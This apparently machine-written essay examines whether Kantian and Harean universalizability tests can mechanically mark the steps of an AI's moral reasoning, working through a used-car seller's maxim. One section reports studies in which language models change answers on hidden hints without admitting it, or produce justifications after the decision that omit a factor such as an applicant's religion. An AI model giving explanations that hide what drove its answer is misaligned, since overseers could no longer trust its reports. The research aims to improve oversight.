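# Universalizability tests as a check on steps of moral reasoning

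## What the tests are and why an overseer might want them

A universalizability test is a way to check a judgment about what someone may do, or the principle behind the action. The person running the test supposes that everyone in a similar position relies on the same judgment or principle, then considers whether it still holds up. The philosophers Immanuel Kant, in the eighteenth century, and R. M. Hare, in the twentieth, gave the two best-known versions. Both look formal, and neither seems to require deciding first which acts are right. That makes them interesting to people who need to check an AI system's written moral reasoning without a list of correct answers.

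Most people know a rough version of the universalizability test. When someone drops a wrapper in the park or slips through a ticket barrier, a bystander may ask, "What if everyone did that?" The bystander usually means that the results would be bad, such as a filthy park or a bankrupt railway. *What would happen if everybody acted like me*, an article in the journal *Philosophy*, grants that something like this plays a considerable part in ordinary moral thought, but distinguishes it from Kant's use of the idea. Kant looked for an inconsistency, either within the universal practice or between that practice and something we cannot help willing, and he tried to avoid arguing directly from consequences.

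### Three demands in one question

The everyday question runs together at least three demands, and a judgment can meet one while failing another.

The weakest test is to judge like cases alike. Someone who condemns a colleague for padding his expenses must condemn the same padding in himself, unless he can point to a difference other than whose expenses they are. Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* summarizes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who in 1977 made this the first stage of universalization. Mackie's example is an ascetic who says that he cannot allow himself certain indulgences but does not condemn them in others. The ascetic breaks the rule, even though he sounds generous. A strong man who favours ruthless competition does not break it, because he can consistently endorse the survival of the fittest for everybody, including himself.

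To challenge the strong man's judgment, one has to make him imagine being one of the weak. This test, familiar from the Golden Rule, requires him to accept the judgment from every position, and Mackie made it his second stage of universalization. The man considers the same act from each person's position, including that of the person it hurts. The result depends on what people in those positions want.

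Kant requires that an agent be able to will his principle for everyone at once. The agent imagines a world in which everyone acts on the principle, and considers whether he could will to act on it there. He does not imagine trading places with anyone. Onora O'Neill, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), stresses the word "could". Kant was concerned with what *can* be willed for all, not what anyone does or would will, so his test does not appeal to the desires, happiness or consent of the people affected. He dismissed the Golden Rule as trivial and denied that his own principle was a version of it.

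Part of the difference is a matter of logical scope. Write $M(x)$ for "person $x$ acts on principle $M$", and OK for whatever standard of acceptability a test uses. Going through people one at a time means checking

$$\forall x\;\mathrm{OK}(M(x)),$$

while imagining the whole practice means checking

$$\mathrm{OK}(\forall x\;M(x)).$$

A principle can pass a test that considers each person separately but fail one that considers everyone acting on it at once. Suppose a plan is OK if it works, and the plan is to borrow money on a promise you don't intend to keep. This may work for any single borrower, but if every borrower did it, no lender would believe the promise and the plan would work for nobody.

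### What Kant and Hare wanted

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant’s Moral Philosophy*, Kant had two aims in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wanted to state precisely the supreme principle of morality, which lies behind ordinary moral judgments, and then to establish that it binds every rational agent, whatever the agent desires. He called this principle the Categorical Imperative. Its best-known wording, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, in the form "in circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve G", and it fails if supposing that everyone acts on it leads to one of two kinds of contradiction. Kant claimed that all duties could be derived from this one imperative. John Stuart Mill thought Kant failed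 grotesquely, because he had found no contradiction in the universal adoption of outrageous rules, only results that nobody would choose. O'Neill replies that Kant made a more careful claim, about what agents can will, and did not need immoral rules to be self-contradictory. The formula's formality would attract an overseer, but some philosophers consider it a flaw, and O'Neill reports that it is unsettled whether the formula is too formal and minimal to yield specific duties at all.

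The Oxford moral philosopher Richard Mervyn Hare (1919–2002) wanted "to find a way of answering moral questions rationally." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* opens with a dream in which he is pleased to have done this, then sees around him the graves of all the other philosophers who thought they had done it too. He agreed with the emotivists, who held that moral language expresses feeling, that no moral facts exist in any full sense of "fact". But he also agreed with Kant that imperatives fall within the realm of reason. For Hare, to say that someone "ought" to do something is to prescribe it for every similar case, including the case in which the speaker is on the receiving end. This leads to his role-reversal test, in which you consider whether you would still prescribe the act if you were in the position of each person it affects, with that person's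 preferences. In *Prescriptivism*, Hare (1998) said that this kind of theory explains the rationality and objectivity of moral thinking better than its rivals do.

Hare also came to believe that the argument, carried through properly, leads to utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the best overall outcome, counting everyone equally. He described Kant's principle as "simply utilitarianism put into other words", which few Kantians would accept. An overseer who uses both tests should therefore not assume that they measure the same thing. They may give conflicting results even when no one has misread either test.

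### Why overseers look for checkable steps

An overseer is a person who marks an AI's reasoning, or a tool that does so for them. Overseers have a lot of moral reasoning to mark, because language models already offer personal moral advice to millions of users, according to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). An overseer canompare the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the known one, but usually can't do this in ethics. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) points out that morally charged decisions come with no answer key, while methods of AI oversight rely on known right answers to show that they work.

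An overseer could mark the reasoning behind a moral verdict instead of the verdict itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue for this in *Beyond Verdicts* because reasonable people hold different moral views, which rules out a definitive set of right verdicts. The MINT Research Lab's *lab overview* makes the same argument about its own tests of AI systems, and calls the properties of good reasoning "still disputed, but plausibly less so". The case for marking reasoning depends heavily on this modest claim, because an overseer would gain nothing from the change if people disagreed about good moral reasoning as much as they do about verdicts.

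Process-based oversight is the general name for marking how a system got to its answer. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the contrast in terms of what a learning system gets to see. Under outcome supervision it sees only how the whole chain of reasoning turned out. Under process supervision it also sees a label for each step, valid or invalid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same contrast as two rewards. The outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward adds up a score for every step,

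$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z_{1:t}$ is the reasoning as far as step $t$, and $r_t$ is the score for that step. A sum of this kind can show where an argument went wrong, which a single 0 at the end cannot. The price is that step scores are harder to collect and, if the designer specifies them badly, easier for the system to exploit.

*The Critical Horizon* says that supplying the labels requires a human expert to evaluate every step or a formal verifier to check each inference. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for step-by-step marking comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that the mathematical results favour it where steps have "verifiable local answers". A moral claim such as "He is under no obligation to mention it" has no obvious local answer of the kind that a line of algebra has. A universalizability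 test might provide one. If a pass or a fail could serve as the local answer, an overseer could mark moral reasoning somewhat as a teacher marks a proof.

For this to work, each step must be small: one claim or inference that an overseer can mark separately from the rest. The nearest precedent in ethics is *MOREBENCH* (2025), for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria covering 1,000 moral scenarios. Each criterion had to be objective, specific to its scenario and "atomic", meaning that it graded a single aspect of the response. The criteria apply to a whole piece of reasoning rather than to its individual steps, but a mark on a step should also cover a single question, because an overseer learns little about either of two questions from one combined mark.

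In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to score the reasoning and the final judgment independently, since a model can reach an acceptable answer by bad reasoning and an unusual one by sound reasoning. The model's task is to take a question and a moral theory and produce a judgment, with a justification that validly derives it from the theory's principles as applied to the morally relevant features of the case. Checking the derivation looks tractable, but choosing the features looks much harder, and they find no general method for it in current work. Universalizability tests raise the same difficulty early on, because someone has to decide which features of the situation go into the maxim.

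### What "mechanical" would mean

A test is mechanical, in the sense used here, if two markers who disagree about ethics would still return the same mark. Suppose a convinced utilitarian and a convinced Kantian separately mark the same step of an argument. If their marks differ because one of them cares more about promises, their ethical views have affected the marking, and the test has not done what an overseer wanted. A clerk with a good enough checklist could run a mechanical test by hand. A process in which a language model simply outputs its own moral judgment is not a mechanical test, even if it looks automatic.

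Published figures for agreement between markers come close to this standard but don't meet it. For *MOREBENCH*, two experts independently decided whether each response met each criterion. Their agreement was high, at 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But much of the moral judgment had gone into writing the criteria, and the markers only had to say whether a response satisfied them. Henselmans and colleagues questioned nine AI models about their verdicts on 200 dilemmas, and two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a model's defence of its reasoning had failed. Those judges were themselves language models, and a raw percentage overstates their reliability if failures are rare. Neither study set out to pair markers with opposed moral views, the comparison that would matter most here.

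Markers can also agree without being right. Two markers would agree perfectly on the number of words in a step, but that number would be useless for judging the reasoning. So an overseer has to know both whether a test is mechanical and whether its results track wrongdoing, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Kantians might also doubt that a mechanical test is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they might think that a competent moral person has, among other things that present AI lacks, a power of moral judgment that rules cannot fully determine. If they are right about that power, a clerk with a checklist will at some point have to judge without it.

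### The used car

Here is a case to try the tests on. A man selling his car knows it has a hidden fault that the buyer is unlikely to find by looking the car over or test-driving it. He asks an AI system whether he has to mention the fault, and the AI advises him that he may stay silent because the buyer has not asked about faults.

Spelled out, the advice has three steps:

1. The buyer has not asked about faults.
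2. A seller may keep silent about a hidden fault if the buyer has not asked.
3. So this seller may keep silent.

The overseer can check the opening claim against what the user wrote, and the conclusion follows from the two claims before it, so whether the argument is sound depends on the claim about what sellers may do. The AI only implied that claim with the word "because", and a reader has to state it before anyone can grade it. An answer key won't help, because sensible people disagree about whether buyers should look after themselves or this kind of silence is deceptive.

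The overseer can turn each of the three demands into a question. Would the AI reach the same verdict if the buyer had written in about the same sale? Would the seller accept the silence if he were the one buying the car? Could he will that every seller in his position kept quiet, and still get what he wants by keeping quiet himself? Because this seller asserts nothing, the answers are less obvious than they would be for an outright lie, which would be close to Kant's own example of the false promise.

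### False positives and false negatives

A test can err in two ways, and the labels for these errors are easy to confuse. In the literature on Kant, a pass is the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong act whose maxim passes, and a false negative is a permissible act whose maxim fails. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) gives the maxim "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th" as an example of a supposed false negative. There is nothing wrong with emptying one's own account, but if every depositor did this on the same day, the banks could not pay.

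Someone who thinks of the test as an alarm for wrongdoing will use "positive" and "negative" the other way round. For them, a maxim that fails the test is a positive result, so the man with the savings account is a false positive.

| What happens | Kant literature | Test as an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong act's maxim passes | False positive | False negative |
| A permissible act's maxim fails | False negative | False positive |

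The swap matters because the two errors have different consequences for an overseer. If silence about the fault is wrong but its maxim passes, the seller receives bad advice marked as approved. If silence is permissible but its maxim fails, the overseer blocks harmless advice. An engineer who reads in the Kant literature that a test produces many false positives, and concludes that it is too strict, will loosen a test that already lets wrong acts through. Here, a "false positive" is a wrong act that passes the test, and a "false negative" is a permissible act that fails it.

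## Stating the principle to be tested

A universalizability test applies to principles rather than individual acts. The man with the faulty car will stay silent on one particular occasion, and nobody can suppose that everyone performs that particular act. Someone must therefore state the policy behind his silence before applying the test, and the result can depend on the wording.

### Circumstance, act and goal

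A maxim usually states the circumstances, the act and the goal. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, takes this form from Onora O'Neill and writes it as a triple, (C, A, G). An agent who wills a maxim adopts it as a policy of doing A whenever C holds. A borrower who wills "When strapped for cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money" therefore commits himself to making a false promise whenever he is strapped for cash.

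The goal has to be there because Kant's test asks whether the plan would still work, and a plan without an aim can't fail. Kant did not always fill in every slot. Richard McCarty notes in About the Groundwork's *Maxims of Action* that Kant's maxims always state a policy of action but only sometimes the circumstances or the end, so even a reader of Kant has to supply missing parts. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that C should describe how things are, not how the agent believes them to be. That suits an overseer, who can look up whether the buyer asked about faults but not what the seller believed. (Logicians who encode maxims for a computer add a restriction of their own, that C must not already contain A or G.)

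Here are three maxims for the seller, from broad to narrow:

> When I am selling something, I will answer the buyer's questions and volunteer nothing, in order to get a good price.

> When I am selling a car with a hidden fault and the buyer has not asked about faults, I will say nothing about it, in order to get the price of a sound car.

> When I am selling a silver 2014 estate car with a worn gearbox to a retired dentist on the second Saturday in May, and he has not asked about faults, I will say nothing about the gearbox, in order to get the price of a sound car.

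All three are true of him. Under a rough version of Kant's test, a maxim passes if the plan would still work with everyone in those circumstances following it, and the result for the same silence depends on which maxim we test. The broad maxim seems to pass, because buyers would learn to ask questions, as they already do in many markets, and people with good cars would still get good prices. The maxim about hidden faults fails, because buyers who knew that every such seller kept quiet would stop paying a silent seller the price of a sound car. The dentist maxim seems to pass again, because it covers perhaps one sale in history, which wouldn't change how buyers behave.

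Kant's practice gives no simple rule for how general the tested principle should be. In an example that McCarty quotes, a man has made it his maxim to increase his wealth by any safe means. He is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant tests the narrower policy that follows from this maxim in the man's situation, denying deposits that nobody can prove, and concludes that if it were a law there would be no deposits at all. McCarty doubts that conclusion but thinks the example shows that maxims come at several levels of generality. Some commentators insist that only a person's most general principles count as maxims, partly because the test often goes wrong on specific ones. An overseer should be a little suspicious of that reason, because it comes close to choosing which principles to test based on the results they give.

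### One act, many true descriptions

G. E. M. Anscombe made the difficulty famous in 1958, when she called Kant's rule "useless" unless something first settles which descriptions of an action are relevant. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, discusses this objection alongside Anscombe's best-known example, in which a man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are correct. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, notes that everyone can move their arms without contradiction, but "I am fatally poisoning the inhabitants of this house" can't be universalized.

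Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, defines it as the problem of finding a criterion for which features of an action should go into its description when someone evaluates it morally. Write $D(a)$ for the set of maxims that truly describe an act $a$, and $T(M)$ for the result of testing maxim $M$. Without such a criterion, the test settles the status of $a$ only if

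$$T(M) = T(M') \quad \text{for all } M, M' \in D(a).$$

The seller's silence doesn't meet this condition, and with some ingenuity one can find descriptions that break it for most acts.

There is some disagreement about which moral theories face this problem. Timmons cites David Lyons's point that simple act utilitarianism escapes it, because an act has the same consequences however anyone describes it. O'Neill thinks the problem, if it is one, affects every approach to ethics except radical forms of particularism, which claim to judge cases without describing them as instances of anything. On either view, it affects universalizability tests. *Acting on Principle* (2013), the second edition of O'Neill's 1975 book on Kant, says that no theory that puts a condition on principles and claims to guide action can avoid it.

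### Tailored maxims

Someone who wants a maxim to pass can exploit all this. Suppose a borrower tests the maxim "I will make a false promise to this person on this date." Only one promise fits, so lending would continue even if everyone acted on the maxim. The maxim seems to pass, but the promise is still a lie, so the result is a false positive. *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023), a set of course notes on Henry Allison's commentary on the *Groundwork*, lists maxims like this among the main objections to Kant's test. One version in the literature names the victim as Hildreth Milton Flitcraft and gives the date as Tuesday, August 21. The dentist maxim, which involves a car, is narrowed in the same way.

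The obvious repair is to ban names, dates and times from maxims. *Formulating Maxims* proposes this rule after working through examples from the Kant scholar Allen Wood, and claims only that it removes some false results. McCarty has a separate reason for excluding the agent's own name. A condition specifies when the agent is to act and when not to, but a man called Ignatz is always Ignatz, so "If I am Ignatz" never rules anything out for him. The ban has the great advantage that it can be applied mechanically. It also handles the case of a saver who plans to withdraw all his money on April 15th, since without the date, universalizing his maxim no longer means that every depositor withdraws on the same day.

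But the ban achieves little. Timmons points out that a description in purely general terms can still pick out one individual, and "a retired dentist with a silver estate car" may well do so. A seller can also make a maxim rarely apply without identifying anybody. Suppose he tosses a coin ten times each morning and adopts the policy "When I have thrown ten heads in a row and the buyer has not asked about faults, I will say nothing about a hidden one, in order to get the price of a sound car." The policy contains no name, date or time, and it applies on about one morning in 1,024.

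An overseer also cannot simply refuse extra details, even though an honest qualification looks the same in writing as a tailored one. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* recommends adding suitable conditional clauses to innocent maxims that fail the test, and argues that this does not create false positives elsewhere. The saver might add "provided the bank can still pay everyone else." Sometimes a detail should change the verdict. Vaccarino Bremner borrows a sequence from Jonathan Dancy in which causing someone pain is wrong, causing it as a lawful punishment is not, and causing it as a lawful punishment to someone unjustly convicted is wrong again.

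### The maxim the agent acts on

O'Neill's solution in 1975 was to test the principle on which the agent really acts or proposes to act. The borrower may have written down Flitcraft's name, but he would have lied just as readily to someone else on another day, so neither the name nor the day belongs in his maxim. Likewise, the result of the toss doesn't belong in the coin-tosser's maxim if he would still have kept quiet after throwing tails. Allison similarly says that nobody has maxims as specific as the ones in the objection.

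This catches most tailoring, because most tailoring is a pretence, but it may not catch all of it. In the course notes, a student doubts Allison's view because people often think of their bad behaviour as very limited, "just this once". Someone who really let the coins decide would also still pass the test. And a person's real intention may not have one correct wording. Vaccarino Bremner quotes Wood's remark that intentions can be described "not artificially but quite accurately" at many levels of detail. For example, the seller meant to keep quiet about the gearbox and, more generally, to volunteer nothing.

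Another drawback, which O'Neill accepted, is that people act on maxims that reflect their ignorance, bias and self-deception. Testing such a maxim can only show whether the agent decided well from his own point of view. In a passage Timmons quotes, O'Neill says that Kant's theory shows "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right." An overseer marking the used-car advice wants to know whether sellers may keep silent, so it is less useful to learn that this seller reasoned conscientiously from his own view of the matter.

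### Publicity

McCarty replies to tailoring differently, by looking more closely at the universalized world. If the Flitcraft maxim were a universal law, everyone would hold it, including Flitcraft. He would know that anyone in need of money would try to cheat him on Tuesday, August 21, so he would be wary of lending that day, and the false promise would get the borrower nothing. Adding details to the maxim does not help the borrower, because everyone would know those details once the maxim was universalized.

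The same reply defeats the dentist maxim. On the second Saturday in May, the dentist would know what the seller's silence meant, so he would ask about the gearbox or offer less.

McCarty's reply works when the victim can tell that the maxim applies to him, but buyers can't see the coin-tosser's coins. They would know only the policy and that about one seller in 1,024 was following it that day. For a fault that costs £2,000 to repair, a careful buyer would therefore take at most about £2 off the price, and the seller would still get very nearly what he wanted. The reply also requires everybody in the universalized world to know the maxim, and a marker who leaves out that requirement will pass maxims that another marker fails.

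### Knowing what matters beforehand

The coin maxim is flawed because coins have nothing to do with whether a seller should be honest. Everybody knows this, but they don't learn it from the test. Barbara Herman holds that Kantian agents need some moral understanding of what they are doing before they use the Categorical Imperative. She calls the source of this understanding "rules of moral salience", which people usually acquire in childhood by growing up among others. The rules alert a person to moral danger and indicate which actions need a justification, but they do not themselves create duties. A decently brought-up seller notices that he knows something the buyer doesn't and that the buyer will be worse off for not knowing it, so he includes this in his maxim and leaves out the dentistry and the coins.

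This repair catches the most of any, but it also gives up the most. O'Neill asks how much is left for the Categorical Imperative to do once such rules are in place, and what shows that the rules pick out the right descriptions. Vaccarino Bremner objects that the rules depend on culture and education, and gives a playground example. Someone who sees "bullying" already has a reason to step in, while someone who sees "teasing" may laugh it off. Two markers with different upbringings could therefore follow Herman's advice perfectly and still test different maxims.

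Timmons would use a theory, rather than upbringing, to identify the morally relevant features of an act. Another of Kant's formulas requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, and Kant derived a list of duties mostly from that idea. For Timmons, the list shows which features matter, such as whether an act is a lie or an instance of malice, avarice or ingratitude. A maxim should mention all and only the relevant features. A clerk could work from such a list, but it would not help much with the car, where the dispute is about whether silence counts as deception. A utilitarian marker would also want a different list. Timmons agrees with Hare, who wrote that in deciding which features are morally relevant "we are already in the moral business." Writing the maxim is therefore not a mechanical step by the standard of two markers with opposed ethical views, even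 if every later step is.

### When a language model wrote the reasoning

O'Neill proposes testing the maxim the agent acts on, but the principle stated in an AI model's reasoning may not be what produces its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it mentions the factors that influenced the output, and they can measure this by introducing a factor and checking whether the text mentions it.

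Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out long working before they answer, acknowledge hints that influence them. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

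How often models acknowledged a hint varied widely with the kind of hint, from 79.4% for the stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for their own supposed earlier answer. This is a problem for anyone marking advice, because social pressure is common in requests for advice and stolen answer keys are rare. The man with the car, for example, is plainly hoping to hear that he can keep quiet.

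These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. A second method, which accepted certain keywords and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. Often the reasoning mentioned the professor without, in Sonnet's judgment, admitting that the answer rested on the professor's view. Young also found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, where an earlier team using less explicit hints had found 39%. Quoting any one of these numbers as the faithfulness of language models would be unwise, and the questions were exam questions, not moral ones. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an overseer who sees only the final answers would miss most of this evidence. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero.

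Even a model's full written reasoning may come after the decision it is meant to explain. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Probes run before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a monitor that read the whole text.

Language models can give different reasons for a moral decision depending on whether they reason before or after deciding. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 trolley problems about whom a self-driving car should save. They asked for the reasoning before the decision in one condition and after it in the other, and a judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types. The reasons leaned more towards outcomes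 when they came after the decision. The share of outcome-based reasons then exceeded the share of duty-based ones by 0.230, compared with 0.052 when the reasoning came first. Reasons given before the decision also correlated more strongly with what the models chose, although the paper does not claim to show causation. An overseer who asks a model to explain a finished verdict may well be testing a principle that the model made up for the explanation.

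Asking models for reasons first does not necessarily reveal the true principle, because it also changed their decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how often models saved the larger group, the average rose from 0.641 to 0.792.

A loan example in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows how a universalizability test can miss the factor that changed a decision. Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications with identical finances, one of which had an added sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model reached different decisions but never cited religion in its reasoning. In one case it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and in the other it found that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The maxim "When an applicant's debts are too high, I will refuse the loan, in order to avoid a default" would pass most universalizability tests, but it leaves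 out the applicant's religious affiliation, which changed the decision.

High-minded wording is no reassurance that a stated principle guides the action. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development, which are associated with universal principles, and did so in nearly the same way whatever the dilemma. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

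### When the principle is unstated

The used-car advice contained no stated principle, so the overseer has to write one. Guessing it from the verdict is risky, because an overseer who picks a principle that would have persuaded a person may be marking an argument the model never made. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral grounds that people and models gave for their judgments and found that they sometimes agreed on the verdict but not on the grounds. On problems about duty, people appealed most often to keeping promises, which made up 26.9% of the principles they named. Models named it far less often and relied more on harm, respect and justice.

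How much faithfulness matters depends on what the overseer is marking. The seller will act on the advice he reads, and "A seller may keep silent about a hidden fault if the buyer has not asked" is a good or bad principle regardless of what went on inside the model. To mark that step, the overseer can ask the model to state its principle in the circumstance-act-goal form and test the result. Faithfulness becomes important when the overseer wants to infer something about the model, such as what it will tell the next seller.

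For that purpose, the overseer can treat the stated maxim as a prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and concludes that models' explanations do help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks explanations more directly. The model proposes a small edit that would change its answer, and the researchers run the edited version to see whether the answer changes. In the car example, the overseer would change one fact at a time. If the buyer's failure to ask is what matters, the advice should change once he asks, but not because he is a dentist. If the advice changes when the seller mentions that he is short of money, his need for money belongs in the maxim's circumstances, and the overseer should test the longer maxim.

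This is the same question the coin-tosser faces under O'Neill's proposal, except that an overseer can rerun a model but not a person. Nobody can vary every fact, though *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates part of the search, and knowing which facts change the answer doesn't settle which of them should. If several wordings survive and all are fair to the text, the overseer should test each one and record the wording next to its mark. If the marks differ, as they did for the seller, a person has to decide which description is right, particularly if the model's training rewarded passes and so may have favoured tailored maxims.

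## Running Kant's test

After writing down a maxim, a person tests it against the Formula of Universal Law, which permits him to act only on maxims that he can "at the same time will" as universal laws. A few lines later in the *Groundwork*, Kant rewords this as a requirement to act as though one's maxim were to become, by one's will, a law of nature, and he uses this second wording in his examples. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, points to other passages in which Kant adds that the person must picture himself as a member of the world he is creating.

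What someone "can will" sounds like a matter of taste, but Kant thought that everybody must reach the same answer about a duty. In his sense, a person can will a maxim as a law if he can do so without contradiction. The procedure goes like this:

1. State the maxim, with its circumstances, act and goal.
2. Imagine the universalized world. Everyone in those circumstances does the act for that goal, as regularly as if by a law of nature. Everyone knows this, and the agent lives there too.
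3. Check whether the maxim can hold and work in that world. If it can't, it has a contradiction in conception, and he may not act on it.
4. If it can, check whether he could rationally will such a world. If he couldn't, the maxim has a contradiction in the will, and again he may not act on it.
5. If the maxim gets through both checks, he may act on it.

For Kant, a contradiction in conception shows that a maxim violates a strict duty, which allows no leeway, such as the duty not to make lying promises. If the contradiction is in the will, the maxim violates a wider duty, such as the duty to help others, which leaves a person some choice about whom to help and how much.

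A person's own plan can be coherent even if its maxim fails the test, and liars often do get the money. Korsgaard describes the formula as a test of whether the reason in a maxim is good enough to serve as a reason for everyone. She adds that anyone interpreting the formula must not build a morality into the idea of a "rational" will. If being rational meant, by definition, being opposed to bad results for everybody, the test would condemn harmful maxims only because that definition already did. An overseer needs the same condition, because otherwise a utilitarian marker and a Kantian marker would each define "rational" to suit their own views.

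### The false promise

A man in financial trouble wants a loan he knows he can never repay. His maxim is "When I believe I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, knowing that I never will, in order to get the money."

In the universalized world, everyone who believes he needs money makes false promises to repay it, and everyone knows this. A lender who hears "I'll pay you back" from a person in need therefore learns nothing. Kant says the lender would laugh at such promises as "vain pretense". The lender keeps his money, so the man can't get a loan by promising to repay it. The maxim fails the first check, so the second is unnecessary.

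The maxim fails because the borrower cannot consistently plan to get money by a promise and also will a world in which such promises get nobody any money. Mill instead understood Kant to mean that a world without loans would be a worse place. Hegel objected to Kant's similar example of a man who keeps a dead owner's deposit, arguing that a world without deposits involves no contradiction unless one assumes that there ought to be deposits. Korsgaard replies that Kant does not need this assumption, because the man himself wants there to be deposits, or loans in the borrower's case, in order to make use of them.

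### The refusal to help

In Kant's other example, a man whose life is going well sees other people struggling with great hardships and thinks it is no concern of his. He will take nothing from them, but he won't help them either. Kant doesn't give this man a goal, so a marker has to supply one, such as keeping his time and money for his own projects.

The man's maxim passes the first check. We can easily conceive of a world in which comfortable people never help anyone, and he would keep his time and money in it. The maxim fails the second check, where he has to will that world, because this produces a contradiction in the will. Kant objects that the man may well need other people's love and sympathy some day, and that by willing this law he would "rob himself of all hope of the assistance he wishes for himself" (translation quoted in Crawford 2002, *What If Everybody Did That?*).

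Crawford thinks this comes close to mere prudence. A man who is confident that he can look after himself may not want any help, and then nothing he wills conflicts with the law. Korsgaard, writing before Crawford, suggests an answer. Some purposes may belong to having a will at all, whatever else a person wants, such as being effective in pursuing one's ends and being free to take up new ones. Nobody can rely on achieving these alone, so even the confident man has reason to want help to be available.

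That answers much of the objection, but Korsgaard only sketches the idea and leaves open which purposes are essential, so two markers could list different ones. The second check is therefore less mechanical than the first, where the marker can take the purpose directly from the maxim.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant never said exactly what kind of contradiction he meant. Korsgaard separates three readings and thinks his language supports all of them, possibly because he did not notice the differences. The three readings give almost the same result for the false promise.

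On the logical reading, the universalized act is inconceivable. Promising is a practice that exists only while people generally follow its rules. If everyone in need made false promises to repay, nobody would accept such promises, and soon it would be impossible to make one. The man would then be imagining everybody in his position making a kind of promise that nobody can make.

The teleological reading relies on natural purposes. In its simple version, an instinct or a type of action has such a purpose, and there is a contradiction if universal misuse would make the instinct or action badly suited to it. Promising, for example, serves to create trust, and it would be useless for this if everyone made false promises. H. J. Paton, a twentieth-century commentator on Kant, had a subtler version, in which a marker considers whether a will that aimed at a harmony of all human purposes could will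 the maxim as a law.

The problem with both versions is that the agent may not share the purpose. Kant argued that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law of ending one's life out of self-love would contradict itself. But a person who wants to die isn't relying on that instinct and may not care whether it works. Paton admitted that his account of the false promise needs the further assumption that kept promises are essential to the harmony of human purposes.

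Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the universalized maxim would defeat the agent's own purpose. Take a maxim $M = (C, A, G)$ and call its universalized world $W_M$. Then $M$ has a contradiction in conception if

$$\text{in } W_M,\ \text{doing } A \text{ in } C \text{ no longer brings about } G,$$

and a contradiction in the will if $W_M$ defeats some purpose that every rational will has. Both checks now use the same sense of "contradiction" and differ only in whose purpose is at stake, the maxim's or the will's.

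Her main argument comes from Kant's account of means and ends. Kant held that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, because to will an end is to regard oneself as the cause that will bring it about. Someone who wills the end but refuses the means therefore commits a practical contradiction. The false promiser does something similar when he relies on a false promise to get cash while willing a world in which it won't get him any.

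On this reading, the test picks out acts that work only because they are exceptions. The liar gets his loan because other borrowers are honest. Helping the poor passes the test because its purpose is to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose. This answers the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who argued against Kant that "succour the poor" must be immoral, since if everyone did it there would be no poor left to succour.

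### Killing for convenience

Promises are a favourable case for all three readings, because a promise depends on a practice that abuse can destroy. Korsgaard calls acts that depend on a practice conventional. She calls killing a natural act, because it depends only on the laws of nature, and it would still work however often people did it. Barbara Herman's example of a maxim of killing is to "kill whenever that is necessary to get what I want".

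Herman's maxim passes the test on the logical reading. A world in which everyone acted on it would be violent and thinly populated, but people can conceive of it, and Herman remarks that Hobbes described it in some detail. Korsgaard's own example, killing children who cry at night more than average in order to get enough sleep, could also be a universal law without logical contradiction.

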